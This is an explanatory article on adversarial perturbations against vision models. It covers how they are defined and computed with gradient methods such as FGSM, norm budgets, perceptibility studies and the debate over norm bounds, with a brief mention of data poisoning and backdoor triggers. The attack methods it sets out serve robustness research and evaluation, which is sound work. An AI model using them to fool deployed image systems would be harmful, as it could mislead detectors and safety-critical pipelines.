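# Adversarial perturbations of images: how they are computed and how they attack classification, object detection and semantic segmentation

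## What an adversarial perturbation is and what it is added to

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an image that makes a trained vision model give a wrong output. Someone computes it by running an optimisation against the model to find the change that does the most damage. The changed image often looks the same as the original to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example. An image classifier called GoogLeNet recognises a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after each input value is changed by 0.007, about the size of the last bit in an 8-bit image.

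Security researchers study adversarial perturbations because an attacker could use them against a deployed system. They are also used to measure how a model behaves on the worst input near a given image, since an ordinary test set covers only typical inputs. They affect models that locate objects or label every pixel, as well as classifiers.

### The definition

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, therefore holds 150,528 numbers. Dividing each by its maximum of 255 puts it between 0 and 1, and writing all of them in one long row gives a vector x. Let f be a trained model and y the correct label of x. An adversarial perturbation is then a vector δ, as long as x, for which

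f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. The last condition ensures that the result is still an image. The changed image x + δ is the adversarial example.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, change the first condition slightly and require the prediction on the changed image to differ from the prediction on the original. The two versions agree whenever the model classifies x correctly. When it gets x wrong, a change of prediction might correct the mistake, so experimenters usually attack only images that the model already classifies correctly and count the rest as errors. The same difference affects reported scores. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, define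 the fooling rate as the percentage of images whose predicted label changes. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so it is not simply 100 minus the fooling rate.

A person should also give the same answer for x + δ as for x, a requirement the formula does not include. Researchers rarely check this image by image and rely on the limit on the size of δ instead. That limit can still allow visible changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is easy to see, and noted that people could still read the digits without difficulty. Wiyatno and colleagues separate "imperceptible" changes from "inconspicuous" ones, which may be visible but arouse no suspicion. They also cite evidence that examples made to fool neural networks can fool people who see them only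 briefly, so the definition should assume a person who has time to look.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Searching for δ requires a number that measures how close the model is to an error. The predicted label alone is not enough, because it stays the same under most small changes to the image and then changes abruptly.

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, so p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, L = −ln p_y. It is near 0 when the model puts almost all its probability on the correct class, and it grows without limit as that probability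 approaches 0. The simplest attacks adjust the image to raise this loss, which training lowers by adjusting the model.

For example, suppose a toy classifier takes an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes the logits 4x₁ − x₂ for "cat", x₁ + 3x₂ for "dog" and −x₁ + 2x₂ for "fox". The correct label is "cat".

| Image (x₁, x₂) | | cat | dog | fox | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | logits | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 | |
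| | probabilities | 0.504 | 0.413 | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| (0.55, 0.45) | logits | 1.75 | 1.90 | 0.35 | |
| | probabilities | 0.415 | 0.482 | 0.102 | 0.879 |

Changing each pixel by 0.05 switches the classifier's output from "cat" to "dog". One could find that change by trial and error in an image with two pixels, but one needs the gradient to find it in an image with 150,528 values.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

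Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input. At each layer after the first, it also computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's input, because the layer before needs it. Training doesn't need this gradient at the first layer, whose input is the image itself. An attack computes it, as ∇ₓL, and uses it to change the image while holding the weights fixed. Computing ∇ₓL takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

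In the toy example the chain has two links. For cross-entropy after softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit equals the probability of that class, less 1 if the class is the correct one. At the first image this gives −0.496 for "cat", 0.413 for "dog" and 0.083 for "fox". Multiplying each by the weight that connects the pixel to that logit, and adding up, gives

- for x₁: −0.496 × 4 + 0.413 × 1 + 0.083 × (−1) ≈ −1.65
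- for x₂: −0.496 × (−1) + 0.413 × 3 + 0.083 × 2 ≈ 1.90

The loss therefore rises if the first pixel becomes darker and the second brighter, which is the change in the table. The gradient gives an estimate of 0.685 + 0.05 × (1.65 + 1.90) ≈ 0.863 for the new loss, while the true value is 0.879. They differ slightly because the gradient is the loss's exact rate of change only at the original pixel values.

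Hidden layers add links to the chain. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote out the case of a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1. If hᵢ is the value of hidden unit i, vᵢⱼ the weight from pixel j to that unit and wᵢ the weight from the unit to the output, then

∂g/∂xⱼ = g(1 − g) Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ(1 − hᵢ) vᵢⱼ.

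Each term of the sum corresponds to one path from the pixel through a hidden unit to the output. The factor g(1 − g) comes from the S-shaped function that keeps the output between 0 and 1. When the model's confidence is very high, say g = 0.999, this factor is about 0.001, which makes the gradient very small.

Input gradients are also used to interpret networks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient of a class score with respect to the image, computed in a single backward pass, to map which pixels affect a classification. A related technique, activation maximisation, searches for an input that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the trained parameters stay fixed during this search. An adversarial attack adds the requirement that the result stay close to a given image.

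### White-box and black-box access

Computing ∇ₓL directly requires the model's architecture and weights. An attack with this access is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the gradients and has to do without them or find a substitute. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker can get. Score-based attacks use the scores the model returns, decision-based attacks use only the final label, and another group computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and relies on it to work on the target too.

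Definitions of "black-box" vary. Akhtar and Mian count an attack as black-box if the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, even if they know its architecture or training procedure. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, would call many of these attacks "gray-box". They add that every attacker knows something about the target. Someone who attacks an animal image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

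Wiyatno and colleagues concede that black-box access is the more realistic assumption about an outside attacker, but they recommend white-box tests because such tests are meant to approach the worst case. A model that withstands attackers without access to its gradients may still fail against one who can use them.

### What detectors and segmentation models output

A classifier gives each image one label and is scored by accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. Object detection and semantic segmentation have more detailed outputs, which can be wrong in more ways.

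An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Many detectors first score many candidate boxes, or proposals, and several of these usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Newer detectors called detection transformers, such as DETR, predict a set of objects directly and skip NMS.

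NMS and the scoring of detectors both measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The boxes share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600, so the IoU is 0.47. A common rule counts a detection as correct only if the IoU is at least 0.5, so this one would fail although it covers 64% of the object. With a shift of 10 pixels in each direction, the IoU would be 0.68.

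The usual summary score is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, the evaluator sorts all detections in the test set by confidence and marks each as correct or incorrect. A detection is correct if its overlap (IoU) with a true box of that class reaches a set threshold and no higher-ranked detection has already claimed that box. The evaluator then goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds.

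If a class has two true objects and three detections which, ranked by score, are correct, false and correct, then precision is 1 at the first object and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. If a perturbation removes the detection of the second object, average precision falls to 0.5. It also falls to 0.5 if the perturbation instead adds a false box with the highest score, because precision is then 1/2 at both objects. We therefore can't tell from a drop in mAP alone whether the detector lost real objects or added false ones.

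A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. It outputs one logit per class at each pixel, and its training loss is typically the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) is computed for each class by dividing the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions by the number in at least one of them. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes. Pixel accuracy and mIoU can differ widely. In a scene with 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, a model that labels everything as road has a pixel accuracy of 90%, but its IoU is 0.9 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so its mIoU is 0.45. An attack that erases small objects from the prediction can therefore leave pixel accuracy almost unchanged.

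None of these scores has a useful gradient, because they all depend on sorting, thresholds or picking the highest logit. An attack on any of the three tasks therefore has to optimise a smooth substitute, called the attack loss. The most familiar attack loss is cross-entropy.

### What it is not

Random noise of the same size usually does far less harm because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If each direction is instead chosen at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for the comparison to hold, and note that zero-mean noise has an expected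 effect of zero along any fixed direction. Training against random noise also gives little protection. A network they trained on digits with random noise of plus or minus ε on each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, against 89.4% for a network without such training.

Optimised noise also has structure. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations from several networks and found shapes that people could recognise, including a frog. The paper does not claim that such features account for the whole effect.

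Blur, fog and compression are natural corruptions, which do not depend on the model that processes the image. Biggio and Roli compare the look of a perturbation spread thinly over all pixels to a slight blurring, but a model's good performance on naturally corrupted images is little evidence of how it will handle a perturbation computed from its own gradient.

An adversarial patch comes from such a computation. It is a visible pattern within one region of the image, where the pixels may change by any amount. Biggio and Roli show that it fits the definition above if the allowed changes are those that keep every pixel outside the region at its original value. This suits attacks on physical objects, where an attacker can put a sticker on a sign but cannot repaint the background.

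An adversarial perturbation leaves the training data and the model's weights unchanged, a restriction that Yuan, He and colleagues include in their threat model (*Adversarial Examples*, 2017). Poisoning, by contrast, changes the model by tampering with its training data. In a variant called a backdoor, the attacker makes the network behave normally until a trigger appears; in one example that Biggio and Roli reproduce, the network classifies a stop sign with the trigger on it as a speed-limit sign. The taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST lists "evasion", the security term for misleading a finished model, separately from "data poisoning" (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025).

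### The discovery of 2013

Deliberate attacks on classifiers began before anyone applied them to images. Biggio and Roli trace them to work from 2004 on spam filters, which spammers could defeat by changing a few well-chosen words. Those filters were linear, and many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would resist such attacks. One group reported in 2013 that its most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio's team suspected that the attack failed because its design suited linear models, so they used the gradient of the classifier itself instead.

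Biggio and colleagues tested linear support vector machines (SVMs, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin), nonlinear SVMs, and neural networks with one hidden layer. As an illustration, they attacked a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, changing an image of a 3 in small steps until the SVM classified it as a 7. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. When they added a term that pulled the image towards genuine 7s, the result was a visible mixture of the two digits, which a person might no longer call a 3.

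Their main experiment was on PDF malware, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past the linear SVM. Attackers did only slightly worse when they knew neither the trained detector nor its training data, and instead trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the detector. The neural networks at first seemed much more robust, largely because the gradient was close to zero over large regions and the search stalled. With the extra term to guide the search, the attack succeeded far more often.

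Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found similar perturbations while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They used an optimisation method called L-BFGS to look for the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. The models included several networks for handwritten digits, the image classifier AlexNet and a large network known as QuocNet. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples". It also reported that an image made to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data, which suggested that the weakness was not specific to a single training run.

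Szegedy and colleagues sought the smallest δ that causes an error, which is a natural way to study a network's sensitivity. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed a maximum distance and sought the most confident error within it. Biggio and Roli later called it a misconception that adversarial examples must be as small as possible, because an attacker who may change an image by a certain amount has no reason to stop at the first error.

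## Choosing the goal, the distance measure and the budget

Computing an adversarial perturbation starts with choosing a goal (which wrong outputs count as a success), a distance measure (how to measure the size of the change) and a budget (how large the change may be). These choices largely determine the result. An ordinary image classifier can get 39% of its test images right under one budget and none under another, so a robust accuracy means little without the goal, distance measure and budget used.

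### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of a cat image in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The targeted attacker needs the model to label it "dog", while the untargeted attacker needs any label except "cat".

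If L is the cross-entropy loss, y the correct class and t the target class, the objectives are

- untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y)
- targeted: choose δ to minimise L(x + δ, t).

The untargeted objective lowers the probability of the correct class, regardless of which other class gains. The targeted objective raises the probability of t, which can be much harder. In the two-pixel toy classifier, changing each pixel by 0.05 was enough to turn "cat" into "dog", but no budget is large enough to turn it into "fox". The "dog" logit, x₁ + 3x₂, exceeds the "fox" logit, −x₁ + 2x₂, by 2x₁ + x₂, which is positive for every image except a completely black one, where all three logits are zero. A targeted success rate therefore depends on which targets the experimenter picks.

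Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often when any error counts. Yet some papers have reported higher accuracy against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, for example a search that got stuck. For a model with only two classes, the two goals are the same.

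### Four ways to measure a change

Most work on adversarial perturbations measures δ with one of four norms:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any value, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.
- ℓ0 is the number of values that change at all. (It isn't strictly a norm, and some papers count pixels, so that a colour pixel counts once instead of three times.)

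In the toy example, the "cat" logit for the image (0.60, 0.40) is 0.20 higher than the "dog" logit. Each change in the table below makes the two logits equal, so any larger change in the same direction switches the prediction to "dog".

| Change to (x₁, x₂) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.0286, +0.0286) | 0.0286 | 0.0404 | 0.0571 | 2 |
| (−0.0240, +0.0320) | 0.0320 | 0.0400 | 0.0560 | 2 |
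| (0, +0.0500) | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 1 |

Which of the three changes is smallest depends on the norm. The first is smallest in ℓ∞, the second in ℓ2, and the third in both ℓ1 and ℓ0.

The same thing happens in full-sized images. Under an ℓ∞ limit, changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so an attack benefits from changing nearly all of them. Under an ℓ0 limit, it can change only a few values, but it can change those to any valid value. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations as going from sparse to increasingly dense in the order ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞.

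Perturbations bounded in different norms also look different. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks produced square noise patterns that became more prominent as the budget grew, while ℓ1 noise stayed fairly localised at small budgets. Six election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and chose by majority vote the budgets they considered imperceptible: 16/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2, 20 for ℓ1 and a single pixel for ℓ0.

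### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Colour values run from 0 to 255 before rescaling, so one step equals 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets each value move by at most 8 steps up or down. A value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Since x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, a value of 250 can rise by only 5 steps, and its allowed range is 242 to 255. (An attack usually works with fractions of a step, which rounding removes when someone saves the image.)

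Papers write this budget as 8/255, 0.031 or 8. Many classifiers rescale their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, often around 0.225. Applying a limit of 0.031 to the rescaled values by mistake allows a change of less than 2 steps instead of 8, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

If all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image change by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2. The table compares it with two more concentrated changes to the same image.

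| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 | 150,528 |
| A 20 × 20 pixel square by 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 600 | 1,200 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 3 |

An ℓ2 budget of 12.2 therefore allows every perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, but it also lets an attacker turn 49 black pixels white, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow.

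The ℓ2 length of a perturbation also depends on image size. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. Changing every value in such an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5, spread evenly, allows a change of about 7/255 per value at this size, but only about 1/255 on the larger image.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends testing a defence under the norm and budget that its developers claim. If they claim robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an ℓ∞ size below 0.1 may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim, because its perturbation could have an ℓ2 length of up to 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image.

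### Two ways to state the problem

A fixed-budget attack looks for the most harmful perturbation of a given size:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

For a targeted attack, the first problem becomes minimising L(x + δ, t), and the condition in the second becomes f(x + δ) = t. The two problems need different algorithms, but Cinà and colleagues treat them as two ways of handling the same trade-off, because a more confident error generally requires a larger perturbation.

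The fixed-budget problem is suited to testing whether an attacker who may change each value by up to, for example, 8 steps of 1/255 can fool a model. The minimum-norm problem is suited to measuring how far an image is from the nearest error. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 steps. Its robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 2/255 and 20% at 8/255, and the median size of the smallest changes is 3/255. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while a fixed-budget attack gives one point per run.

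Accuracy at a single budget can give an incomplete picture of a model's robustness. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran a standard set of four attacks at several ℓ∞ budgets. They compared ordinary models with adversarially trained models, which are trained on adversarial examples computed against the model as it learns. The table gives some of their results as the percentage of images classified correctly.

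| Model | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.7 | 39.2 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 74.4 | 68.3 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-50 on bird photographs, ordinary | 73.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both ordinary models score zero at 8/255, the budget that most papers use, but their scores differ greatly at 1/255. The bird photographs are 224 × 224 pixels, so the same ε allows a much larger total change than on CIFAR-10. But distinguishing 200 bird species is also a harder task, so image size may not fully explain the difference.

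### Does a small ε mean an invisible change?

Researchers often describe perturbations within these budgets as imperceptible. To check, they commonly use two measures of how similar images look, SSIM and LPIPS.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), from 2004, compares small matching windows of the two images. If the windows a and b have means μₐ and μ_b, variances σₐ² and σ_b², and covariance σₐb, their similarity is

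SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐb + c₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. The score for the whole image is the average over windows, and identical images score 1. SSIM takes into account that texture hides noise. If we add or subtract 8/255 at random at every pixel, a window of plain sky scores about 0.48, while a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about 0.99.

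Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from 2018, feeds both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations at several layers. At each position, it scales the activations to a length of 1 and adds up the squared differences, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It then averages these sums over positions and adds the averages across layers. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

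*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for its large dataset of adversarial images designed to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures.

| ℓ∞ budget | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

They declined to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, arguing that a low LPIPS score shows that the measured distortion is low, but not that a person can't see it. They also found "clearly measurable structural changes" at the two larger budgets. LPIPS scores varied at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07, almost as large as the mean.

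Such scores are easier to interpret when an attack is compared with harmless edits. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 and SSIM of 0.892 for its attack at 8/255. Saving the same images as high-quality JPEGs gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. Measured by LPIPS, the attack was about as noticeable as the two-pixel crop, although the paper acknowledges that some changes are visible on close inspection.

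Two attacks can have similar SSIM scores but different LPIPS scores. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) compared two attacks at 3/255. SSIM was about 0.96 for both, but LPIPS was 0.24 for the first and 0.38 for the second. They considered the first attack reasonably imperceptible, even though its LPIPS score equals the RAID average at 16/255. The image sizes differed, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but a fixed LPIPS threshold clearly can't determine whether people will see a perturbation.

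Asking people is more direct. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 participants ten bird photographs each, both unaltered and perturbed at four budgets, and asked whether each image had been altered. Participants noticed most of the changes at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, but they usually missed the smallest ones. A change of 1/255 still reduced the ordinary bird classifier's accuracy to 0.2%. An attack on an undefended model can therefore succeed almost every time without being noticed, but it is wrong to describe changes of 8/255 as invisible.

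These participants had seen examples of perturbed images beforehand, so they knew what to look for. Other studies have found lower rates. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images were perturbed identified 42% of one attack's images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In a second test, which compared four attacks at 16/255, participants were asked to pick the 20 most perturbed of 40 images. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% of those from two others. All 40 images were perturbed, so these percentages measure only the attacks' relative visibility, but they show that perturbations with the same ε can be much easier or harder to see.

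### The dispute over norm bounds

The budget ε doesn't determine what people see, so its continued use needs a justification. Critics argue that a norm is a poor substitute for human perception and that real attackers don't keep their changes within a norm limit.

Good evidence supports the first criticism. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of adversarial images and concluded that the usual norms do not correlate with human judgement. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues more generally that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

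Two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice but changes many pixel values substantially, especially along edges. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. None of the results fell within the usual norm budgets, although they looked very similar to the originals. A small norm also doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, because a small change in the right place can remove an important edge, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. Raising the budget ε doesn't fix this, since images at the same distance from an original can look very different.

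Gilmer and colleagues make the second criticism at length. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily because viewers will tolerate it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Attackers can also often choose their starting image, and may submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which is easier if a defence has lowered the model's accuracy on such images.

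They also tested a well-known defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When they changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digit readable, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends norm bounds against the objection that real attackers can make larger changes than the bounds allow, but often can't control every pixel. Anyone can compute a norm and get the same answer, whereas nobody has a formal definition of when two images mean the same thing. Norm bounds also make it possible to prove that no perturbation within ε changes a prediction, while a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. The paper considers robustness to small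 norm-bounded changes a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and a basis for robustness to other kinds of change.

Ian Goodfellow was on both sides of this argument. He and his co-authors originally intended the norm bound as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because any image close enough to a labelled one could be assumed to have the same label. They hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, reported that the solutions so far did not seem to. In a footnote, however, Goodfellow defended small-norm research as basic research that might help security later. His slides for *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) include the reminder that "the norm ball is not the real game".

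An attack can limit LPIPS instead of a norm, as in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). LPIPS follows human judgement more closely, but it relies on a neural network that an attacker can also fool. *R-LPIPS* (2023) notes that such measures inherit the sensitivity of the networks inside them, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images the measures rate as closer to a third.

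Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the norm bound as a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for robustness that let researchers compare methods quantitatively. They say that researchers attacking language models rarely have such a limit and find progress harder to measure, and that even the norm-bounded problem remains largely unsolved.

I think the best argument for norm bounds is that failing the test reveals a real weakness, even though a model that passes may still fail against other changes. This argument holds only if ε is small enough that no allowed change alters the correct answer. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) questions whether 8/255 meets this condition on the small images of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. A fair number of the attacks that fooled one unusual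 model also changed what people saw in the image. The evidence is preliminary, but if it holds up, some of the "errors" in such tests are answers that a person would also give.

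## Computing a perturbation within a fixed budget

After choosing the goal, the norm and the budget, an attacker has to find the perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that raises the attack loss the most. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact answer. Deep networks have no such formula, and there are too many allowed values of δ to try them all, so attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The simplest attack takes one step along the gradient, and stronger attacks take many.

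### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and used it to turn the panda into a gibbon. It treats the loss as if it changed in a straight line around the original image. If g is the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y), with one entry gᵢ per pixel value, then for small changes

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attack has to make the remaining sum as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so we can choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Together these choices give

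δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

which raises the estimated loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

Under an ℓ2 limit, the pixels share one budget, and a large change to one leaves less for the rest. The sum above is the dot product of g and δ, which equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so the best step is

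δ = ε · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂.

Under an ℓ1 limit, the best step changes only the value with the largest gradient, by the full budget. Applying these three rules to the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits of the two-pixel toy classifier gives the three changes we compared in the previous section. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target class and reverses the step to lower it.

As a slightly larger example of the sign rule, suppose a linear classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ from four pixels and labels the image "cat" when the score is positive. All four pixels are 0.5, so the score is 1.0. To lower it, the attack darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others.

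| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Sign step, ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Gradient step of equal ℓ2 length | 0.406 | 0.547 | 0.359 | 0.594 | 0.15 |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 8, so the sign step lowers the score by 8ε. With ε = 0.1, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and the answer remains "cat". The score reaches zero at ε = 0.125, and any larger budget changes the answer. The gradient step in the last row has the same ℓ2 length as the sign step, 0.2, and lowers the score slightly more, but it changes the third pixel by 0.141, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1.

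For a linear model, no perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget does more harm than the sign step, so if the sign step doesn't change the prediction, no perturbation within that budget can. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the attack on logistic regression, a linear model with an S-shaped output, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A sign step with ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate on test images from 1.6% to 99%.

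### Why random noise of the same size fails

There are 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by a fixed amount. With ε = 0.13, only the one that pushes every pixel in the harmful direction flips the four-pixel classifier's decision, so a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding.

A random pattern is much less likely to match the sign step in a larger image. In the earlier example of a logit with 150,528 equal-sized weights, changes in the harmful direction moved the logit by about 15, and random changes typically moved it by 0.04. For an image with n values and equal-sized weights, the sign step moves the score √n times as far as a typical random pattern. That ratio is 2 for four pixels and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The typical random shift is one standard deviation, so to match the sign step, a random pattern would have to produce a shift about 388 standard deviations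 from the average.

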